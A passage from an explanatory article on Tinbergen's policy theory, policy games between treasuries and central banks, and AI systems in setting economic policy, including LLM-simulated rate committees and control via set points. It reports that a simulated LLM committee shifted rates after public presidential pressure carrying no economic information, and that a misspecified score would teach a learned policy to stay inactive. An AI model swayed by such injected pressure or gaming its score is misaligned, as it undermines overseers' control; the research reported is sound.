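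The method's assumption about expectations fails if people treat a rate rise as a sign that the central bank knows something they do not. The method also relies on a linear model, so it is better suited to studying changes in how the bank responds to shocks than changes in its inflation target.

Barnichon and Mesters (2023), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy*, use similar evidence to ask whether a policy could be improved. They need only the effects of policy surprises and a forecast of how far each target will be from its desired value under the current policy. The best correction then comes from Theil's formula with no penalty for moving the instruments, and it is zero if the policy is already optimal. For the two-year oil shock, with equal weights on the four outcomes, the formula gives:

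| Surprises whose effects the economist knows | Change in this year's rate | Change announced for next year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.56 |
| This year's rate | +1.10 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Both years' rates | +0.10 | +0.59 | 1.55 |

With only one column, the economist can tell that the policy is wrong and improve it, but cannot find the best policy. Montiel Olea and colleagues describe the result in such cases as the best policy among the paths that the available surprises can produce. This description does not allow for noise in the estimates, which favours smaller corrections.

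In an earlier version, *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy Evaluation* (2022), Barnichon and Mesters applied the test to the Federal Reserve, using its own forecasts and equal weights on inflation and unemployment. They found that since 1990 the best correction to the current interest rate had averaged only 0.25 percentage points in either direction. But the Federal Reserve should have cut rates faster in early 2008, and during the recession that followed, the lower bound kept its rate about 1 percentage point too high. They concluded that it should have used announcements about future rates more. In *Policy evaluation with sufficient macro statistics* (2026), they applied the approach to the European Central Bank's record from 1999 to 2023.

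This kind of advice still depends on whether people believe the announcements. In the last row of the table, the bank promises to raise next year's rate by 0.59 points. When next year comes, the bank would do better to raise it by only 0.2 points, and people who expect this will respond less to the promise.

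## Several policymakers acting on the same economy

A treasury and a central bank usually plan with each other's likely responses in mind, but Mundell's agencies reacted only to the latest results. Tinbergen's theory leaves out this interaction because, as Nordhaus (1994) notes in *Policy Games*, it assumes a single policymaker.

Economists treat several policymakers acting on the same economy as players in a game, and usually look for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each policymaker, in which no policymaker could lower its own loss by changing only its own instruments.

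From 2005 onwards, Nicola Acocella, Giovanni Di Bartolomeo and Andrew Hughes Hallett applied Tinbergen's count to each actor separately. An actor satisfies what they call the golden rule if it has at least as many independent instruments as independent targets. (The golden rules of growth theory and public finance are unrelated.)

### Two theorems

Acocella and Di Bartolomeo (2005), in *Non-neutrality of economic policy*, prove the main results for a model without time. Let z be the list of actor 1's targets and z* the values it wants. These targets depend on its own instruments, u₁, and on the other actor's, u₂:

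z = R₁u₁ + S₁u₂ + d

Actor 1's loss is a weighted sum of squared deviations from its targets, and changing its instruments adds nothing to this loss. Actor 1 satisfies the golden rule if the rank of R₁ equals the number of its targets.

The ineffectiveness theorem states that if one actor satisfies the golden rule, the other's policy has no effect on the targets they share. The proof takes S₁u₂ + d as given for any u₂, so actor 1 faces Tinbergen's original problem. Because R₁ has full rank, actor 1 can choose a u₁ that makes z equal to z*. Its loss is then zero, and any setting that misses a target would give it a larger loss. So z equals z* in every equilibrium, whatever actor 2 does or wants. Actor 2's instruments, however powerful, only change how far actor 1 has to move its own.

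According to the non-existence theorem, no equilibrium exists if both actors satisfy the golden rule and want different values for a shared target. By the argument above, the target would have to equal both actors' desired values at once, which is impossible.

If the two actors instead agree on the target's value, many combinations of their instruments can produce it, and they may fail to settle on one. Acocella and colleagues describe this as a coordination failure. Suppose two agencies both want a target to rise by 1, and each can raise it alone. If each expects the other to do nothing, both act and the target rises by 2.

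Shared goals help when neither policymaker satisfies the golden rule alone. Suppose two agencies hold one instrument each and have the same loss function, with two targets. In equilibrium, neither agency can reduce the loss further by changing its own instrument, which gives one condition per instrument. A single policymaker with both instruments would meet the same two conditions, so if the instruments are independent, the agencies hit both targets without any formal agreement. Acocella and colleagues call such a group an implicit coalition.

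### A conflict over one target

The smallest example of a conflict has one target and two instruments:

y = u₁ + u₂

Actor 1 wants y to be 1 and actor 2 wants it to be 0. Actor 1's best response is u₁ = 1 − u₂, and actor 2's is u₂ = −u₁. Substituting the second into the first gives u₁ = 1 + u₁, which has no solution. If the actors took turns, actor 1 would choose 1, actor 2 would choose −1, actor 1 would then choose 2, and so on without end.

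Now suppose that each actor also bears a cost of c times the square of its instrument:

L₁ = (y − 1)² + cu₁² and L₂ = y² + cu₂²

Setting the slopes to zero gives u₁ = (1 − y)/c and u₂ = −y/c. Adding the two gives y = 1/(2 + c), so an equilibrium exists for any positive cost:

| Cost, c | u₁ | u₂ | y | Actor 1's loss | Actor 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
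| 0.1 | 5.24 | −4.76 | 0.48 | 3.02 | 2.49 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | −49.75 | 0.50 | 25.50 | 25.00 |

With a penalty of 0.1 on instrument use, the actors set their instruments at about 5 in opposite directions, and y ends up near the middle of their two targets. If neither had acted, y would have been 0, and their losses would have been only 1 and 0. They could also have reached almost the same compromise by setting both instruments at 0.24, for losses of about 0.28 and 0.24. A lower penalty increases the losses from the conflict because each actor uses so much more of its instrument.

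Limits on the instruments work differently from costs. If moving the instruments costs nothing but neither can go beyond 5 in either direction, actor 1 sets its instrument to 5, actor 2 sets its own to −5, and y is 0. Actor 2 gets exactly what it wants because it can cancel everything actor 1 does. If actor 1's limit is 6 instead, y is 1, which is exactly what actor 1 wants.

### The public as one of the actors

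Some results about anticipated policy follow from the same count of targets and instruments. In the earlier example of a promise the central bank gains by breaking, the bank wants zero inflation and output 2 per cent above normal, but output rises only if inflation exceeds what people expect. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo treat the public as a second actor. Its instrument is its forecast of inflation, and its target is output at the normal level, which it reaches by forecasting correctly.

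The public satisfies the golden rule because it has one instrument for one target, but the bank does not, because it has one instrument for two targets. Output is therefore at its normal level in equilibrium, whatever level the bank would like, and inflation is 2 per cent. If the bank cared less about inflation, inflation would be higher. If it did not care about inflation at all, both actors would control output and want different values for it, so no equilibrium would exist and inflation would rise without limit.

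In *Controllability in policy games*, Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2006) derive as special cases many other claims that monetary policy is powerless. Comparing the number of targets with the number of instruments also helps to explain when such claims fail. If a trade union that sets wages cares about inflation as well as employment, it has two targets but only one instrument, wages, so the central bank regains some influence over employment.

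### The theorems over time

Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2007), in *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping Targets*, extended both theorems to economies that change over time, with actors who follow feedback rules. Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella (2008), in *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability Under Rational Expectations*, then added a public that looks ahead. Their model is like the one Hughes Hallett and colleagues used to study announcements, except that each actor has its own instruments:

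y(t) = Ay(t−1) + Byᵉ(t+1) + C₁u₁(t) + C₂u₂(t) + v(t)

Actor 1 satisfies the golden rule if the rows of C₁ for its targets have full rank. It can then offset the effects of the past, the public's expectations and the other actor, and hit its targets in every period. The rest of the proof is the same as before. Dynamic controllability is not enough, because an actor that can reach its targets but not hold them leaves room for others to influence the outcome.

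Di Bartolomeo and colleagues solve the equations for all periods together. They state that this is always possible, but with one variable and two periods, for instance, the method fails if A times B equals 1. The theorems need an assumption that rules out such cases.

They apply the count to a central bank and a government with one instrument each:

| Central bank's targets | Government's targets | Result |
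|---|---|---|
| Inflation and output | Inflation and output | Both influence both |
| Inflation | Inflation and output | Inflation is where the bank wants it |
| Inflation | Output | Each hits its own target |
| Inflation | Inflation, at a different value | No equilibrium |

The third row depends on fiscal policy affecting inflation other than through output, as it does in their model. If both policies worked only through total demand, as in Tobin's argument, targets for inflation and output would both amount to targets for demand, and the two actors would be in conflict even though they shared no targets.

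Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest real cases for the last row, including the United States in the 1970s and Europe in the 1980s, when both authorities saw inflation as the main problem. These examples are hard to accept as they stand, because inflation did take some value in those years, so something must have stopped the escalation. A model without an equilibrium omits whatever that was, such as a cost, a limit or a political settlement. The result is more useful as a warning that two authorities will push against each other until something outside the model stops them.

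### A treasury and a central bank

Nordhaus built a model of this conflict for the United States. A simplified version uses the running example, in which demand changes by:

y = −s − 0.5r

As before, s is the change in the budget surplus and r the change in the interest rate. The central bank wants demand unchanged because it fears inflation. The treasury wants demand to rise by 2 but would rather not change its surplus, so its loss is (y − 2)² + s². The bank satisfies the golden rule because it has one instrument for one target, but the treasury has one instrument for two targets.

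The bank's best response is r = −2s, and the treasury's is s = −1 − 0.25r. Both hold when the surplus is 2 lower and the interest rate is 4 points higher, which leaves demand unchanged. If the treasury wanted demand to rise by 4, it would cut its surplus by 4 and the bank would raise the interest rate by 8 points, again leaving demand unchanged.

The bank may regret this outcome too, because private saving is constant in Nordhaus's model, so investment falls by as much as the surplus does. But with the surplus given, the interest rate does not affect investment, so a bank that cares about investment sets the same rate as one that does not. Such a bank controls demand completely even though it has two targets and one instrument.

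Nordhaus considered the early 1980s the clearest example of such a conflict. President Reagan's tax and spending policies raised the deficit, measured as if the economy were at high employment, to about 3 per cent of national product in 1984–86. The Federal Reserve continued to fight inflation, and real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) were 2 to 4 percentage points higher than in earlier periods. Nordhaus argued that neither side had wanted this combination of high deficits and high rates, and that it resulted from "tugs-of-war" between them.

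Blinder (1982), in *Issues in the Coordination of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, gave a similar explanation while the episode was under way. In his version, the treasury and the central bank each choose between expansion and contraction. The treasury most wants both to expand and the central bank most wants both to contract, but both prefer easy money with a tight budget to tight money with a loose budget. The treasury does better by expanding whatever the central bank does, and the bank does better by contracting whatever the treasury does, so they end up with tight money and a loose budget.

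The episode fits the theory but does not prove it. Blinder warned that opposed policies can be part of one plan. Some economists at the time wanted high interest rates to discourage house-building and tax incentives to encourage business investment. He thought the Reagan administration appeared to have adopted this mix.

The harm may also have been moderate. Blinder compared results from two large models of the American economy. In both, the government ran roughly balanced budgets for 15 years from the mid-1960s, while looser monetary policy kept unemployment the same. Output at the end was 1.6 per cent higher in one model and 1 per cent higher in the other.

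The theory also predicts lower inflation where the central bank is independent. Nordhaus found this pattern in industrial countries between 1960 and 1989. But countries that strongly dislike inflation may be more likely to make their central banks independent, so the correlation is weak evidence that independence itself lowers inflation.

### Costly instruments and slow reactions

Under the strict definition, every costly instrument is also a target, so an actor with instrument costs never satisfies the golden rule, and neither theorem applies exactly. Acocella and colleagues therefore advise economists to include such costs only where an actor really bears them.

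The ineffectiveness theorem remains a good approximation when the controlling actor's costs are small. Suppose the central bank in the example cares only about demand and bears a cost of 0.01 times the square of its rate change. The treasury then raises demand by 0.07 instead of the 2 it wants. If the multiplier is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the treasury raises demand by 0.44. The non-existence theorem fails once both actors have any cost, though the equilibrium that replaces it can be very wasteful.

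Actors also move at different speeds. A central bank can change its rate within a day, while a parliament may pass one budget a year. If the faster actor satisfies the golden rule, it can respond to everything the slower one does, and the ineffectiveness theorem holds for most of the year. In the conflict over y, actor 2 would keep y near 0 if it were the faster one.

The theorem is less reliable when the controlling actor reacts late. Suppose a new treasury wants to undo the deficit in the example and raises its surplus by 2. If the central bank waits to see the economy weaken before it cuts its rate, demand first falls by 2. Nordhaus put the usual delay between a policy and its effects at one and a half to two years. A government that faces an election before then may keep a deficit it dislikes, even though the bank would eventually offset the effect of removing it.

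He described President Clinton's 1993 budget package, which aimed to cut the annual deficit by $143 billion after five years, as a high-stakes gamble that monetary policy or private spending would make up for the lost demand. Unemployment then fell every year until 2000, so the gamble succeeded.

### Moving first or reaching an agreement

Acocella and colleagues state that both theorems also hold when one actor moves first and the others follow, but the non-existence theorem fails in the simplest case. If actor 1 chooses u₁ before actor 2 chooses u₂, actor 2 sets u₂ = −u₁ and y is 0. Actor 1 cannot change this, so all its choices are equally good for it, and an equilibrium exists. The conflict has no equilibrium only when neither actor can choose after seeing the other's choice.

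The ineffectiveness theorem survives whenever the controlling actor moves last, but the order of moves can still matter a great deal. Suppose the central bank announces that it will keep demand unchanged whatever the treasury does, and the treasury believes it. The treasury then knows that a deficit would bring only higher interest rates, so it leaves its surplus alone. The following table compares this with other arrangements, for a bank that cares equally about demand and investment and so has a loss of y² + s²:

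| Arrangement | Surplus | Interest rate | Demand | Bank's loss | Treasury's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to the other | −2 | +4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Bank announces its rule first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| They minimise their combined loss | 0 | −2 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Treasury controls both instruments | 0 | −4 | +2 | 4 | 0 |

The announcement makes both sides better off without changing demand, as Nordhaus found in his fuller model. He also found cases in which the central bank would do better to give up its independence than to continue the conflict. In the table, the bank loses 4 whichever it does. If it cared more about investment than about demand, giving up its independence would be the better choice.

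Both theorems can cease to apply under a binding agreement, because the two actors then behave as one. In the conflict over y, they could settle on 0.5 without loss to either. In the table, an agreement gives the treasury some influence over demand, which rises by 1. But an actor that already hits all its targets has no reason to bargain. A central bank that cared only about demand would refuse the agreement, and so would one that had already secured the outcome in the second row. An agreement is most likely where neither side fully controls the outcome, or where the conflict has become harmful to both.

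Blinder doubted that closer coordination would always help. The authorities may disagree because one of them has the wrong goals, the wrong model of the economy or a poor forecast, and nobody knows in advance which authority that is. He compared them to a learner and an instructor in a car with two sets of controls. The instructor's controls should normally override the learner's, but not if the designer cannot tell who will sit in which seat. It may then be safer to let each driver partly cancel what the other does, and accept an occasional stalemate to avoid a crash.

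## Where AI systems now take part in setting economic policy

Tinbergen's equation, y = Ru + d, is the same whether a person or a computer program chooses u. AI systems help economists forecast d and estimate R. In private firms, they set prices, approve loans and trade, which can affect R because R depends on how firms behave. But an AI system holds an instrument in Tinbergen's sense only if it sets one, such as an interest rate or a tax rate, without a person approving each change.

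By late 2026, many central banks used AI for advice, and many private firms used it in their own work. AI systems appear to have operated public policy instruments only in simulations.

### Advice to central banks

In a survey from late 2024, 33 per cent of the central banks that replied said they discussed AI extensively for internal use, 62 per cent moderately and 5 per cent not at all. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international organisation owned by central banks, reported these figures to the G20 group of large economies in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025).

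Most of the monetary policy uses in that report help to forecast d. In one, a program picks out social media messages about prices and sorts them by whether they point to higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. The balance between the groups gives a daily measure of what people expect. In another, a neural network estimates how much of services inflation comes from expectations and how much from other causes, such as high demand. The BIS also retrained language models on central bankers' speeches and research papers, which raised the models' accuracy at interpreting monetary terms from 50–60 per cent to about 90 per cent.

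Central banks could use AI to test announcements too. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) simulated 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, gave them transcripts of the European Central Bank's press conferences and had each one forecast euro interest rates at three maturities. A central bank could show a draft statement to such a panel before publishing it and reword the parts the simulated traders read in conflicting ways. Announcements can act as extra instruments, so the bank would be getting advice about part of R.

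More recent tools can carry out whole analyses. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) presents a set of workflow instructions, verified model specifications and reference works for central bank economists. An ordinary AI coding agent can use these files to do econometric work. It could estimate the multipliers, although it would face the same thermostat problem as a human economist.

Central banks' interest in AI has kept growing. The European Central Bank devoted a speech, *AI and monetary policy* (2026), to the subject in July, and the BIS published a further survey report, *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), in October. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments at central banks rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, almost 50 per cent higher than in the two previous surveys.

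The BIS observed in April 2025 that many central banks were only beginning to adopt AI, despite their enthusiasm. NDTV reported on a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, whose working group consisted of ten central banks with about $6.5 trillion in assets. More than 60 per cent of respondents said that AI did not yet support their core operations, and the banks that had adopted it most were the most cautious. "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people," one participant said. None of these surveys covers finance ministries, which control taxes and spending.

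Advisers can influence how an instrument is set even when they have no authority to set it. In the running example, a government that overestimated k, the response of capital flows, raised the interest rate by 2 points instead of 3.2. If advisers had supplied the wrong estimate, ministers would still have made the decision, but the advisers' error would have caused the 1.2-point shortfall.

The European Central Bank already uses machine learning to forecast inflation and to assess inflation risks in real time. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) distinguishes between using an algorithm to sort data and using it to produce forecasts, scenarios or recommendations that policymakers rely on. Mustacchi argues that the more a system influences which risks a central bank considers relevant, the less it matters that people formally make the decision.

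### AI in private firms and markets

Private use of AI is common but may still be too shallow to change R much. More than 90 per cent of Japan's financial institutions use generative AI, according to a Bank of Japan survey covered in Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026). Most of them consider it usable but in need of improvement in every area. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, warns that banks are adopting AI in decision-making faster than they are building oversight of it. Economists told Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, that AI use among firms in general was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

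Heavier use of AI could weaken or strengthen a policy instrument. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) models investment funds outside the United States whose algorithms receive only noisy signals of American interest-rate surprises. A fund that cannot tell a real surprise from noise should respond less to both. If such funds handle half the capital in the running example, and the noise is as variable as the surprises, they respond half as strongly as other investors and k falls from 0.5 to 0.375. To hit the same two targets, the country then has to raise its interest rate by 4.3 points instead of 3.2 and cut its budget surplus by 4.1 instead of 3.6. Algorithms that interpret central banks more accurately than people do would have the opposite effect.

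AI could also make the response of markets harder to predict. When k averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, Brainard's method gave a rate rise of 2.5 points. If algorithmic trading doubled the standard deviation, the best rise would be 1.5 points. NDTV reported that the main concern of the central banks in the think tank's survey was that AI-driven behaviour could "accelerate future crises".

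Pricing software affects a different multiplier. In the earlier model of anticipated policy, contracts fixed half of all wages and prices, and an anticipated one-point rise in money growth raised output by a third of a per cent. If firms used AI to revise prices more often and this cut the fixed share to a quarter, the same rise would increase output by only 0.2 per cent and inflation by 0.8 points.

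In these examples, the instruments' effects become stronger, weaker or less certain, but the rank of R stays the same. An economist who estimated R before firms adopted the new software would still get the settings wrong.

### Public instruments without case-by-case approval

Neither the BIS reports nor the think tank's survey describes a central bank that lets an AI system set a policy instrument without a person approving each decision. In Mustacchi's account of the European Central Bank, AI contributes to the analysis but people make the decisions.

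Governments let simple formulas operate some policy instruments. The United States adjusts its income tax brackets for inflation every year by a method written into law. Hong Kong's monetary authority has promised to buy US dollars at 7.75 Hong Kong dollars and sell them at 7.85, so at either limit the market determines how much it buys or sells. Anyone can work out in advance what these formulas will do. That would be much harder with a large neural network, which people would have to judge mainly by testing it.

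### Learned rules for taxes and interest rates

Economists have tested AI operators in simulated economies, mostly with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. For economic policy, the score is usually the negative of a loss function like Theil's.

In an early example from 2020, researchers at Salesforce, an American software company, trained a program called the AI Economist to set income tax rates for simulated workers, who were learning at the same time how to respond. Its tax schedule improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent compared with a leading formula from tax theory. The simulated workers gathered materials and built houses, so the result shows that the method can work but gives little guidance on real tax rates.

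Work on interest rates has stayed closer to real data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a study in which Hinterlang and Taenzer fitted equations for the American economy to quarterly data from 1987 to 2007. They then trained a program to set the interest rate in this simulated economy, which included a lower bound on rates. Compared with common versions of the Taylor rule and with the rates the Federal Reserve set, the program's best linear rule reduced the central bank's loss by more than 35 per cent, and a nonlinear rule reduced it by 43 per cent.

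The comparison with the Federal Reserve favours the program, because it could train on an artificial economy fitted to the same years, while the real committee had only one attempt and did not know the equations. Lucas's critique also applies, because the artificial economy's equations stayed the same when the policy rule changed. Hinterlang and Taenzer partly addressed this by testing their rules in eleven other models, of a type in which households and firms usually look ahead. Inflation and output varied less under the learned rules than under the Taylor rules.

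The survey also covers a learned policy that sets fiscal and monetary instruments together. On average, it stabilised the economy at least as well as a method that recalculates its whole plan every period, and it performed better under asymmetric shocks. It learned to use transfers between blocs.

More complex methods do not always perform better. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared nine learning methods with a Taylor rule and other simple baselines. One of the simplest methods did best. It keeps a table of how well each interest-rate change has worked in each state of the economy. Its average score was −615, give or take 310, so the ranking may be partly due to chance.

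*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a language model. The model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, receives the state of a simulated economy and a summary of how economic news has changed. It then chooses an instrument and a setting within fixed limits. The simulator computes the next period and the model chooses again, making four decisions in all. The score rewards a fall in the weighted sum of squared misses and subtracts a penalty for large policy moves, so this is Theil's problem, with a language model choosing the policy instead of a formula.

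Before training the model, Dubey and colleagues tried out some actions chosen by hand:

| Situation and action | Size of action | Loss without action | Loss with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, rate cut | 0.05 | 216 | 219 |
| Recession, rate cut | 0.50 | 216 | 248 |
| Rising costs, rate rise | 0.25 | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Each of these standard responses made the score worse. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the short period over which they measured the loss, since interest rates take several quarters to work. A program trained on such a score would learn not to use the instruments. Its inaction would be unrelated to Brainard's reasons for caution, and a longer scoring period might correct it. An error in the simulator could also produce the same figures. The paper describes the training experiment in detail but leaves its main results to a later version, so it is not yet known whether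 the training works.

### Language models as a rate-setting committee

Other experiments use language models to imitate the people who set interest rates. The largest, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, the twelve-member body that sets rates at the Federal Reserve. Each simulated member runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and has a biography, a record of policy views and the economic data available at the time. The members discuss the economy and then state the rates they favour. The chair proposes a rate and the committee votes. If a majority dissents, the outcome is the median of the members' preferred rates.

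Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this committee on 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026 and compared its decisions with the real ones. The errors below are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

| Method | Average error, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a rate change | Right direction in those 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same members' opinions, combined by a formula | 7.5 | 13.6 | 90.5% |
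| Assume no change | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The discussion hardly affected accuracy, since a formula that combined the members' initial opinions did about as well. It mainly brought members into agreement, and dissent rose by about 40 per cent without it.

GPT-4o's memory of the Federal Reserve's decisions probably explains little of the result. The model recalled 97 per cent of the decisions when Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it directly, but the average error was 8.2 basis points for meetings before the end of its training data and 9.1 for the 22 meetings after it. Nine of the ten largest errors also came at meetings whose outcomes the model could recall. In an earlier version of the paper, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) simulated the July 2025 meeting and got a rate of 4.42 per cent. They ran that test hours before the real meeting, according to George Washington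 University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*, and the Federal Reserve then kept its range at 4.25 to 4.50 per cent.

Smaller studies disagree on how well language models predict these decisions. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75 per cent accuracy for the meetings of 2023 and 2024, or 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. Someone who always predicted no change would have been right nine times. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) tested debating models on 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025. Their F1 score was only 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Without debate, the models strongly tended to predict no change. The two studies used different measures and years, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

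Such results do not show that a language model could replace the Federal Reserve's committee, though some readers have taken them as a reason to do so. Blockworks' *SimFOMC*, an article in a financial newsletter, argues that a language model able to predict reliably what people will do in their jobs could do those jobs. But before each meeting, Kazinnik and Sinclair reset the simulation to the real interest rate and gave it the real committee's latest statement and its members' speeches. A simulation that replaced the committee would lose these inputs, and its errors could build up from one meeting to the next.

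An accurate imitation would also repeat the committee's mistakes. To judge an operator, economists need to know what happens to inflation and employment under its decisions, as in Hinterlang and Taenzer's study. The backtest measures only how close the simulated interest rate was to the real one, so it cannot show which committee was right when the two differed. In 2022 and 2023, when inflation was high, the simulated rates were on average 16 basis points below the real ones, mainly because the simulated committee raised rates by half a point when the real one raised them by three-quarters.

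### The proposal for an algorithmic Federal Reserve

On 26 November 2026 the *New York Times* published a guest essay by Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and biographer of former Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan, headlined "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots." Mallaby wrote that, thanks to advances in AI, "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come", and he proposed calling the system Milton. Fitzgerald (2026), who has argued for a similar change for almost two decades, quotes the passage with approval in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*.

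The name recalls Milton Friedman, whom Mallaby's essay praises, according to Fitzgerald. Friedman's best-known proposal was that the money supply should grow at a constant rate, which a central bank can manage without AI. An AI system would be useful only if policy responded to a wide range of news, and Friedman distrusted that kind of discretion.

Such a system would also have to settle questions on which experts disagree. In *Central Banks in a Bind*, an October 2026 episode of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the economist Adam Posen said that the Federal Reserve was far behind in its response to inflation and did not need much more information. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, had said that week that there was time to gather more. Whoever designed Milton would have to decide how much evidence it should wait for.

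An algorithm might protect policy decisions from political pressure. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested this, though with simulated people and not a system designed to resist pressure. In their simulation of the July 2026 meeting, the President demanded a rate 100 basis points lower. When only the chair received the demand, the other members outvoted the chair's proposal and the rate hardly changed. When the President made the demand publicly, the committee set a rate about 10 basis points lower, although the message contained no economic information. A public demand for a higher rate raised the rate by a similar amount. A central bank that used language models would therefore have to control what text they receive, or test how much such messages affect them.

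The design of the simulated members mattered far more. Kazinnik and Sinclair also ran the committee through a period of rising unemployment and persistent inflation. When they replaced four of the twelve members with past policymakers who worried most about inflation, the interest rate ended the year at 4.06 per cent. With four who worried most about employment, it ended at 2.38 per cent. Both runs used the same data, so the difference came entirely from the committee's membership. In an algorithmic central bank, the designers would decide how to weigh inflation against employment, either openly in a loss function or less visibly through training and instructions.

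Mustacchi objects that an algorithm cannot defend a decision in public or take responsibility for an error, while the European Central Bank has to explain its policies to citizens and their representatives. In her view, any person kept in the process must be able to understand, question and reject what the system produces. She wants central banks to be able to reconstruct what a system contributed to a decision, who reviewed it, whether anyone overruled it and who took responsibility for using it.

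She wrote about AI as an adviser, but the objection is stronger when AI sets policy itself, because no official would review each decision. Its strength also depends on the type of program. With a linear rule like Hinterlang and Taenzer's, anyone with the economic data can recompute the interest rate, which isn't possible with a human committee. A committee of language models can produce a transcript of its discussion, but the transcript may not show what caused the decision. In either case, a parliament would need someone to hold to account when inflation missed its target. New Zealand's government could dismiss the governor of its central bank. If it replaced a program instead, the people who chose the program and set its targets would still have to answer for the miss.

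## What the rule implies if AI systems hold the instruments

When an AI system sets some of a government's instruments, the people in government control fewer columns of the multiplier matrix. They may still be able to reach their targets, depending on how the AI responds to what they do and on who chooses its goals. So far, AI systems seem to have set these instruments only in simulations.

Write u_H for the settings that people choose and u_A for those the AI chooses. The matrix R then splits into two blocks:

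y = R_H u_H + R_A u_A + d

Tinbergen did not have AI in mind. The calculations below extend the earlier examples, and they are not published findings about AI.

### A budget set by ministers, an interest rate set by AI

In the running example with k at 0.5, suppose ministers set the budget surplus, s, and an AI system sets the interest rate, r. If the AI never moved the rate, the ministers would have one instrument for two targets. But an AI with its own target will adjust the rate whenever the budget changes, which alters what ministers can achieve with the budget.

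If ministers raise the budget surplus by 1, imports fall and the external balance improves by 0.3. An AI that has to keep the external balance unchanged then lowers the interest rate by 0.3/0.65, or 0.46 points. The lower rate adds 0.23 to demand, so demand falls by 0.77 in total instead of 1.

If the AI has to keep demand unchanged instead, it answers the same budget by cutting the rate by 2 points, which offsets the whole fall in demand. The budget then has no effect on demand at all. It still affects the external balance, but in the opposite direction from before, because the lower rate drives out capital:

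| Effect of raising the surplus by 1 | Interest rate constant | AI holds external balance | AI holds demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | −1 | −0.77 | 0 |
| External balance | +0.3 | 0 | −1 |

The last column is an instance of the ineffectiveness theorem, with the AI as the actor that satisfies the golden rule. The ministers' rank is one in all three columns because they have only one instrument that still affects any target. Rank measures how many targets they can choose independently, but not which ones. A government that cares mainly about unemployment would much prefer the middle column to the last.

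In general, if the AI responds to people's settings u_H by the rule u_A = G u_H + g, people face the matrix R_H + R_A G instead of R_H. If the AI holds M targets exactly, M rows of that matrix are zero, so the matrix has rank at most N − M.

An AI could also offset most, but not all, of the budget's effect on demand. If it offset 90 per cent, ministers could still raise demand by 2, but only by cutting the surplus by 20 per cent of national income.

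Ministers might not realise what had happened, because the thermostat problem would make fiscal policy look weak in the data. To find the real cause, an economist would have to notice that the interest rate falls by 2 points every time the surplus rises by 1.

### Set points as instruments

Ministers who cannot set the interest rate may still be able to tell the AI what to aim for. Let y₁* be the change in demand that they give it as its set point. The AI then sets r = −2(s + y₁*), and the ministers' two choices have these effects:

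| Effect on | Budget surplus, up 1 | AI's set point for demand, up 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0 | +1 |
| External balance | −1 | −1.3 |

This matrix has rank two. To raise demand by 2 and improve the external balance by 1, ministers give the AI a set point of 2 and cut the surplus by 3.6. The AI responds by raising the interest rate by 3.2 points. The government would have chosen the same changes to the surplus and interest rate if it had controlled both instruments itself. The set point counts as an instrument in Tinbergen's sense because it is a quantity that the policymaker sets directly.

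Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach a compatible view from cybernetics and management theory. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range chosen by a person outside the system. By this definition, people can control an outcome without directing every action of the machine that produces it.

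Ministers cannot use set points to control more outcomes independently than the AI can with its own instruments. If they gave the AI a target for demand, another for the external balance and a weight for each, they could adjust four numbers, but all four would act through the interest rate. For any given budget, the possible results would lie on one line, along which the external balance improves by 1.3 units for each unit that demand falls.

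Control also depends on how often people can change the set point. If a law fixes it for five years, ministers can control two targets independently when the law comes up for renewal, but only one the rest of the time.

Ministers can compensate for an AI that misses its set point by a predictable proportion. If demand rises by only 0.8 for each 1 they ask for, they can ask for 2.5 to get 2. An erratic response is worse, because the set point then becomes an instrument with uncertain effects, and Brainard's reasons for caution apply to it.

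### Goal independence and instrument independence

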